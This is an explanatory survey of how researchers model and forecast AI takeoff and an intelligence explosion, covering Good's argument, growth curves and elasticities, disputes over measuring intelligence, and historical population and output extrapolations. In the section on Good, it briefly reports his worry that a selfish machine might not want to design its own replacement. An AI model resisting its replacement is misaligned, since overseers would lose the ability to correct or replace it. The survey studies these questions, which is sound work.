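# Methods for modelling and forecasting AI takeoff and an intelligence explosion

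## What a takeoff forecast tries to predict

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because better AI does more of the research behind the next AI, or does that research better. Both ideas involve recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The loop can exist without an explosion if it only speeds up research by a fixed multiple, or if the gains shrink with each round until they hardly matter. Forecasters have tried to predict the loop's effects and their timing since at least the early 1960s. They began with informal argument, and now also extrapolate trends, use equations from the economics of innovation and run simulations with dozens of parameters.

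### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

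Good had been working on the idea for some years. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM, already described a machine that designs a better machine than itself. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) added a sequence of steps: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He used "explosive" to mean development far faster than in any science before.

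Good's conclusion requires the design step to repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good's wording implies this repetition, with one system creating a second and the second creating a third. Each machine's gain in design ability must also keep up with the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If a machine designs twice as well as its predecessor but the next improvement is four times as hard to find, progress slows even though the machines keep getting better. Good's argument also treats design as the only constraint, but a new machine may need factories, experiments and time as well. Good also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

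### Five questions under one word

Someone who forecasts a takeoff may be answering any of five questions: whether progress accelerates, when the change starts, how fast it goes, whether it is sudden or continuous, and where it stops. When asked to be specific, people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff turned out to mean quite different things. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of usages, was written in response to this confusion.

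Acceleration and speed are the easiest pair to confuse. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster and changing nothing else. Every year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, which might be dangerous, but the growth curve would keep its shape. Measuring speed also requires a start and an end point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time from an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff to one much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who starts from a different level of ability will report a different speed for the same events.

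Good made specific predictions about when the self-improvement loop would start, and they were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors count against his sense of timing, but they aren't evidence about what the loop would do once it started.

A takeoff's continuity is separate from its speed. As CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains, a fast takeoff can be continuous if the rapid progress follows a predictable pattern, and a slow one can contain surprising breakthroughs. This matters because forecasters can use measurements of earlier systems to anticipate smooth change, even when it is fast, but may be unable to anticipate a jump. Good's 1962 essay comes close to predicting a jump. He supposed that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many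 times more than one with a lizard's, but that spending a small percentage more would then be enough to produce a baby Newton.

Two people could agree on everything else about a takeoff and still disagree about whether it ends slightly or enormously above the best human researchers. Good thought it "odds on" that machines faced no ceiling just below gifted human thought, but he did not ask how far above that level they might climb. Ord lists several things that could stall an explosion before it reached any limit of intelligence itself: the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, gaps in the training data, or some defect in the AI that began the process.

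A forecast can answer one question and leave the others open. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an AI evaluation group, estimated when AI will do more than 99% of the work of AI research and development. His median estimate was 2032. Kwa calls this a prediction of timelines, not of takeoff, by which he means the later passage from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. The model settles much of the rest by assumption. The automated share of the work rises along a smooth curve, so it cannot jump. Capabilities cannot grow faster than exponentially unless the supply of labour or computing power does, so the model cannot test whether the feedback loop would produce such growth by itself. The equations also include no level at which progress must stop. The model projects research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035,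 but Kwa adds that takeoff could go faster than this if AI acquires superhuman judgement about which research to pursue, which the model does not treat separately.

### Kinds of growth

Much of the dispute over takeoff is about the shape of the growth curve. The table compares four shapes that come up repeatedly, each for a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year.

| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
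|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Faster than exponential | grows by 100%, then 200%, then 300% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 2 | infinite | none |

The hyperbolic row reaches 4 after eighteen months, 8 after twenty-one months and 16 about six weeks later. It then doubles infinitely many more times before the end of the second year.

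Forecasters use elasticity, a concept from economics, to predict which shape a feedback loop will produce. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and its algorithms improve 0.5% faster as a result, the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the staff would then raise the pace by about 41%, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

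In a feedback loop the output comes back as an input. Let A stand for the level of some AI ability. A common model makes the speed at which A rises depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here k is a constant and p is the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the level already reached. If p = 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one, and growth is linear. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Growth is hyperbolic for any p above 1. The table's last row has p = 2, so each doubling of A quadruples the speed. If p is just above 1, the curve still goes to infinity in a finite time, but much later. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the whole series takes about fifteen years.

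In this model, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. Ord shows that this follows from the model's equation and is not true of accelerating growth in general. If the speed of improvement is some function f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral is finite. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A·log(A), so the quantity stays finite on every date even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. A forecaster who sees growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third can therefore conclude that growth is accelerating, but not that it is hyperbolic.

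Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Hyperbolic models are meant to fit for a while, possibly across a very large range of ability, until some limit applies. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also expect friction to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before the infinite point, but they consider it unknown at what level this would happen to AI research. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

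### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A growth curve needs a measurable quantity, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so many forecasters track the resources that go into AI instead. One of these is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. The computation needed to match its performance has since fallen by a factor of about three a year.

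Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that keeps its 1,000 chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has the effective compute of 2,000 chips running the old methods. For the field as a whole, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also mention an estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5.

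How fast ability grows depends on both the growth of effective compute and how much ability that compute adds. If effective compute grows tenfold each year and each further step in ability takes ten times as much as the last, ability rises linearly, by one step a year. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

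### Black-box and component-level models

Forecasts also differ in how much of the causal process they model. A black-box model extrapolates some overall quantity, such as world output or a capability score, without modelling what produces it. A component-level model represents factors such as researchers, computing power and algorithms separately and links them with equations. Most forecasts fall between the two.

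The extrapolation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is near the black-box end. It extends the recent trend in time horizons and reaches tasks of several months by mid-2028. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model from METR is in the middle, with eight parameters that connect human labour, computing power, algorithmic efficiency and the share of research AI can do. The AI Futures Project's model is close to the component-level end. It has 33 parameters and treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

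Extrapolating a trend requires few assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to change. According to the AI Futures Project, the time-horizon trend could slow if chips and investment grow more slowly, or speed up as AI contributes to research. A model that represents each component separately can include both effects, but it needs a number for every component. The group acknowledges that only some of its own numbers are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa built a smaller model partly because complicated models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and are harder to understand.

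### Why the question has become practical

For decades the first stage of Good's loop was hypothetical. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading developers. At Anthropic, by the company's own count, AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. On 28 September 2026 Chan and colleagues published a warning to governments that this automation might set off an intelligence explosion, by which they mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The 22 authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's report for The Next Web, *The window for action may close* (2026).

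The signatories asked policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways to pace and constrain an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society for its effects. They called the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judged that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level an explosion would require, though newer systems were probably getting close. They left a precise test of whether an explosion has begun to later work.

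## Whether intelligence and self-improvement must be defined first

Testing whether an intelligence explosion has begun requires a measure of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. Critics object that if nobody can say what intelligence is, the claim that it will grow explosively has no clear meaning. They also object that, even with a good measure, a forecaster who cannot say how AI improves AI has little reason to expect the growth to last. Good's definition avoids part of the measurement problem because it only ranks his machine above every human at each intellectual activity, without giving either a number, but a growth curve still requires numbers.

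### Arguments that do without a definition

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recommends defining intelligence by example. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off, they would build a false theory into the question. It would be safer to point at the hot orange stuff coming out of a heap of sticks. Yudkowsky similarly describes intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds and work out gravity.

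Yudkowsky also formally defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without using much computation. The chess computer Deep Blue could only steer chess games towards a win. Yudkowsky advises against relying on this definition here, because there is hardly any historical data on how well a mind hits narrow targets.

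A precise definition can also exclude the thing it was meant to describe. Yudkowsky cites one under which an isolated program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it) rises. This complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But a program that rewrote its own code for a week and then solved a major problem in biology would matter just as much if its complexity had stayed the same, so the proof does not limit the kind of self-improvement people worry about.

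The philosopher David Chalmers went further and took intelligence out of the argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) begins by restating Good's reasoning as a sequence of machines, each more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. The crucial premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. This premise would fail if, for example, a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

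Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is any capacity people care about that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will rise over successive generations of systems and H will rise with it, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process.

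Suppose programming ability, G, grows by 10% with each generation. A hundredfold increase in G then takes 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in the capacity H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73. The argument therefore needs G to keep amplifying itself for that long and H to rise with it, but it doesn't need G to grow forever. Chalmers accepts that the condition on H is not trivial. For example, the ability to calculate might rise with G while wisdom did not.

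In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers defended the argument for an intelligence explosion against critics who disputed its measure of intelligence. Daniel Dennett objected that human concerns would distort any human measure of intelligence. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be important. Selmer Bringsjord tied higher intelligence to a higher class of computation, one that no ordinary computer can reach. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it.

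In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They do not know the exact relationship between capability and research, since it depends on poorly understood returns to intelligence. But to test for acceleration, they need only the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to capability, which they think it may be possible to measure without fully understanding AI capabilities.

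Their loop also gives the same answer on any scale of capability, because capability is only an intermediate step and its units cancel. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises a capability score by 6%, and each 1% rise in the score raises research effort by 0.1%. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises research effort by 0.6%. Squaring every score changes the first step to 12% and the second to 0.05%, but the product is still 0.6%.

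This answers much of the objection about the quantity, but not all of the objection about the process, because an elasticity measured today can change later. Cunningham and colleagues also call the link from capabilities to research the hardest part to measure, and write that measuring it requires a scientific understanding of AI capabilities, which is still at an early stage. This is hard to reconcile with their hope of doing without such an understanding.

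### Chollet's objection: intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an isolated, improvable intelligence in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that no intelligence is truly general, because every mind is specialised for a particular body, environment and set of problems. He also argued that circumstances limit what a mind can achieve, which is why most people with exceptional IQs do not solve exceptional problems, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot raise its intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output.

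Chalmers had already answered similar objections from commentators who stressed understanding, embodiment and culture. He replied that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, designers can give AI systems both, and the argument can proceed with these larger systems. Yudkowsky's informal notion of self-improvement is similarly broad. It covers whole populations of AIs and includes building a better chip factory or earning money to rent more servers.

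These replies address Chollet's premise about the lone brain, but they make self-improvement depend on things like factories and institutions, which take time to build or change. His argument therefore still applies as a claim about how quickly an AI's surroundings can improve along with it. Settling that claim requires evidence about factories, experiments and organisations rather than a better definition of intelligence.

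Chollet later proposed his own definition. His 2019 account, as described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. By this definition, a system that gained new skills only because its developers gave it far more data and computing power would be more capable but not more intelligent. Forecasts of capability and intelligence could therefore differ for the same machine.

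### Thorstad's objection: what grows, and why it should keep growing

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level of it. He asks for a clearer definition only when someone makes a very large claim about how much intelligence has grown or will grow.

Thorstad's example is computer hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts this must explain what sense of "intelligence" makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design better machines. If intelligence instead grows more slowly than hardware capacity, exponential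 growth in intelligence would require faster than exponential growth in hardware.

One reply is to drop the claim about vast multiples of intelligence. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Another reply is to forecast algorithmic efficiency instead, which has a clear unit. Thorstad's demand still seems fair when someone predicts a machine "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person without saying how intelligence is measured.

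Thorstad's other main objection is to the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average human, suggesting that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers.

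Chalmers can answer the charge of confusion by talking only about design ability, as his argument about G allows. But this makes the Turing example even weaker because, as Thorstad points out, it's not obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that Turing's advantage over an average person was small. Current AI systems contribute to AI research, so researchers can now look for the effect directly. However, they would be measuring it over a limited range, and Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's doubts about such evidence.

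Yudkowsky accepts loose definitions but also wants an account of the process. He illustrates why with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its neutron output doubled every two minutes because each generation of neutrons produced 1.0006 times as many in the next. Only 0.6% of those neutrons emerged with a delay. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

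Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he understood neutrons and uranium. He could not have worked out where the danger lay from earlier readings of the reactor's output alone. Nobody understands the possible designs for minds that well, so Yudkowsky hopes only for rougher predictions, such as whether improvements in cognition will be enough to produce further improvements. For the same reason, he distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from past growth without explaining what causes it.

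### Rankings, scales and logarithms

Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't show how much more intelligent one system was than another. A growth rate depends on the numbers someone assigns to the systems as well as on their order.

Chess ratings show how much this matters. Elo, the usual rating system, converts a difference in rating into odds of winning, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table tracks a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, with draws ignored.

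| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, while its chance of winning levels off. This weakens part of Thorstad's evidence. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and he concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Measured in odds, those gains would be exponential. The survey also found linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding and modelling oil reservoirs. Converting Elo to odds does not affect those results, but they also depend on a choice of scale that needs to be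 defended.

Elo is, apart from some constants, a logarithm of the odds, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If a capacity doubles with every generation of machines, it grows by 100% each time, but its logarithm to base 2 goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, which are increases of 100%, 50% and 33%. The same machines therefore show proportionate gains on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers concedes that this is a problem for his argument, because for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence.

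Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the choice of measure than whether it looks linear or exponential. If a hyperbolic curve takes a year to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve's logarithm rises by the same amount with each doubling, so it also goes to infinity at the two-year mark. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one measure reaches infinity at a finite date, any similar measure does too, even if growth looks linear on one and exponential on the other before then.

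An elasticity of capability growth depends on the scale used to measure capability, so a forecaster who measures one has to name the scale. The loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it begins and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit in the computing power needed for a fixed task. Their condition for capabilities themselves to accelerate contains an extra term that does depend on the scale. For that scale, they use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to the index, the exponential grows by the same percentage each time, while the index grows by a smaller and smaller percentage.

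### Infinities that come only from the scale

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Reliability, the chance that the system completes a given task correctly, describes the same performance but can never exceed 100%. In the table, the mean time between failures follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity after a year. The reliability figures assume that failures occur at random, at a constant rate within each month.

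| Month | Mean time between failures | Chance of an hour's work without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 6 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 9 | 4 hours | 78% |
| 11 | 12 hours | 92% |
| 12 | infinite | 100% |

In the last month, the first measure goes from 12 hours to infinity while the second rises by eight percentage points. Ord compares this to a black hole's event horizon, where the equations of 1916 became infinite. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. The two measures are not "similar" in Ord's sense, because only the first can grow without bound.

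A system's time horizon is rather like its mean time between failures. If the system's failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 50% time horizon would be about 0.69 times that mean, and if either were infinite, the other would be too. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system could do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark perfectly, however long they were. According to Ord, such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

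A curve fitted to time horizons may reach infinity at a particular date, but it predicts at most perfect reliability on one family of computer tasks, not infinite intelligence. Ord shows that truly runaway growth requires successive rounds of AI improvement to get shorter, and working for longer without an error does not necessarily shorten them.

### Rival definitions of an explosion

Researchers who agree on which quantity to measure can still disagree about what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises as the technology improves, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. This acceleration can be temporary.

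Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion by how strongly the growth rate responds to progress. With human labour and computing power held constant, past some level of technology, every further 1% rise must increase the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. Ord distinguishes growth that eventually overtakes every exponential from the narrower class that reaches infinity in finite time, which he calls singular growth.

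The table applies these definitions to four paths for a quantity A. In one path, the growth rate climbs from 10% to 100% a year as A rises, then stays at 100%. The formulas give the speed of improvement, dA/dt, in the other three.

| Definition | Growth rate climbs to a ceiling | A·log(A) | A·(log A)² | A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | yes, during the climb | yes | yes | yes |
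| Faster than every exponential (Ord) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Infinity in finite time (Cunningham and colleagues, Ord) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sustained proportional rise in the growth rate (Tadepalli) | no | no | no | yes |

On Ord's path A·log(A), the growth rate, log(A), rises forever while A stays finite. Cunningham and colleagues would call this self-sustaining acceleration but not an intelligence explosion. It also fails Tadepalli's test, because a 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by about 0.14% when A is a thousand but only 0.07% when A is a million, and this effect keeps falling towards zero.

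Squaring the logarithm produces growth to infinity in finite time, even though the response of the growth rate still falls towards zero. This path is an explosion under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, but it does not satisfy the inequality in Tadepalli's. Tadepalli notes that in his own model, his definition is equivalent to growth to infinity in finite time. The model's elasticities settle at constant values as technology improves, so neither logarithmic path can occur in it.

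Over a short period, a record of rising growth rates could fit any of the four paths, so the kind of explosion a forecaster predicts may depend on the formula chosen to extend the record. Chan and colleagues use another test in their warning, the compression of years of advances into months or less. A permanent tenfold speed-up of research could satisfy that test and fail all four in the table, because the growth rate would jump once and then stop rising.

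### Narrow and broad capabilities

Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency avoid many of these problems of scale, but they leave out gains in intelligence. Ord argues that they describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly an explosion in the supply of AI labour. The same chips run more and more AI researchers, none of which needs to be any smarter. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

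Tadepalli observes that counting researchers in this way implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students could outdo him, a forecast must track what AI can do as well as how much of it there is.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so the loop can accelerate while broad capabilities do not. They admit that this division is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

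Progress in broad capabilities depends on how much efficiency gains improve them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 20% a year and each 1% gain raises broad capabilities by 0.5%. Broad capabilities then grow by roughly 10% a year. If efficiency growth later triples to 60% a year but each 1% gain raises broad capabilities by only 0.1%, their growth slows to roughly 6% a year, even though the self-improvement loop has accelerated.

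This could happen if broad capabilities need data that better algorithms cannot replace. It could also happen, according to Ord, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that requires a way to check whether an answer is right. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute, which in Chalmers's terms would be an explosion in G without one in H.

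However, the two kinds of capability may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and update themselves during use. This could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

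## Black-box models: extrapolating growth without a mechanism

A forecaster who doubts that anyone understands self-improvement well enough to model it can leave out the mechanism and extrapolate from past growth. The forecaster chooses a series of measurements and a type of curve, fits the curve to the measurements, and reads off its later values. The forecast can hold even if the individual causes of growth change, but only if they keep producing the same overall pattern. For example, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has continued through several changes of hardware.

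The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) presents strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows additively, by a constant amount each year. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 in the first year. After 20 years, exponential growth gives 122 and additive growth gives 120, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After 200 years, they give 732 and 300.

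### A date for infinite population

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". On that date, they calculated, world population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they had fitted a simple growth model to 24 published estimates of population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their result was

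N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and 179 billion divided by 63.6 is 2.8 billion. The true figure was about 3 billion.

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining years go by. This is hyperbolic growth with p very close to 2, the same shape as the last row of the first table in this report. The three engineers loosely reasoned that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The formula, however, contains only population and time.

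The method fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7%, but it later went wrong. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
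| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

The growth rate departed from the formula before the total population did. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. But in the years just after 1960 population had grown faster than the formula predicted, and this lead took decades to disappear, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change for about a quarter of a century. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms population was still ahead in 1994.

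The link between prosperity and births had changed. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. Extra output stopped producing extra people, which ended the feedback. The 1960 paper calculated that holding population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and predicted that a mechanism for doing so would be extraordinarily hard to establish. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, mostly because parents chose smaller families.

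Their stated uncertainty of about five and a half years either way was also much too small, because it assumed that the type of curve was right. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, gives another setting that fits reasonably well and puts the infinite point around 2100. The authors also reassured readers that they were extending their evidence by only 4% in time. Measured by population, the extension was enormous, since their curve has about five doublings in the first 1,958 years and infinitely many in the last 69. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

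### World output as one accelerating curve

Economists later found the same shape in much longer records. In 1993 Michael Kremer studied population and economic growth over the last million years. According to the summary in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. If L is population, this means

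dL/dt = c·L²

which is again hyperbolic. Kremer derived such growth from a set of economic equations in which people produce technology and technology supports more people. His curve therefore has a mechanism behind it, and the mechanism indicates where to look for a break. Hyperbolic growth should end when population stops responding to output, as it did.

World output has behaved similarly. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling took after AD 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

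Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tried to make such extrapolations more statistically sound. The usual method fits a smooth curve and treats each departure from it as a separate error. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that this method can fit any shape, including the Manhattan skyline. His model treats history as one path that a random process might have taken. Growth depends on current output, which random shocks push up or down, so a plague or a good century affects all later growth. The model can therefore give probabilities for future paths as well as a single best curve.

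Roodman's model, fitted to many millennia of world output, predicts that an explosion to infinity is practically certain, with a median date of 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson gives a less exotic version of the model's result, which is a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% recently.

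In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), Roodman calls his model's near-certain prediction of infinite output implausible, though he doesn't think this is enough to discredit the method. The model fits the stable growth of recent decades poorly, and he suggests that a model with several variables might do better. If natural resources are one of them, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that a wide range of futures is credible, which is a much weaker claim than a predicted date for an explosion and is better supported by the evidence.

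Davidson's explanation of the missing acceleration still makes the long record somewhat relevant to AI. If AI can do people's work, extra output can pay for more AI workers. This would restore the link between output and the number of workers, which broke when people began having smaller families. The historical curve cannot show whether AI will be able to do people's work.

### World output as a few separate jumps

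The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a sequence of periods of exponential growth, each with its own steady doubling time. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted a sum of four exponentials to two million years of world output and found that each period multiplied output by a few hundred before a faster one took over. A later post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, gives rounded doubling times: 35 million years for the growth of animal brains, 250,000 years for human foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Hanson also writes there that each transition took less time than one doubling in the period before it.

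If the next change resembles an earlier one, dividing 15 years by the earlier speed-up gives the next doubling time.

| Change | Speed-up | Next doubling time if it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to foragers | 140 times | 39 days |
| Foragers to farmers | 250 times | 22 days |
| Farmers to industry | 67 times | 82 days |

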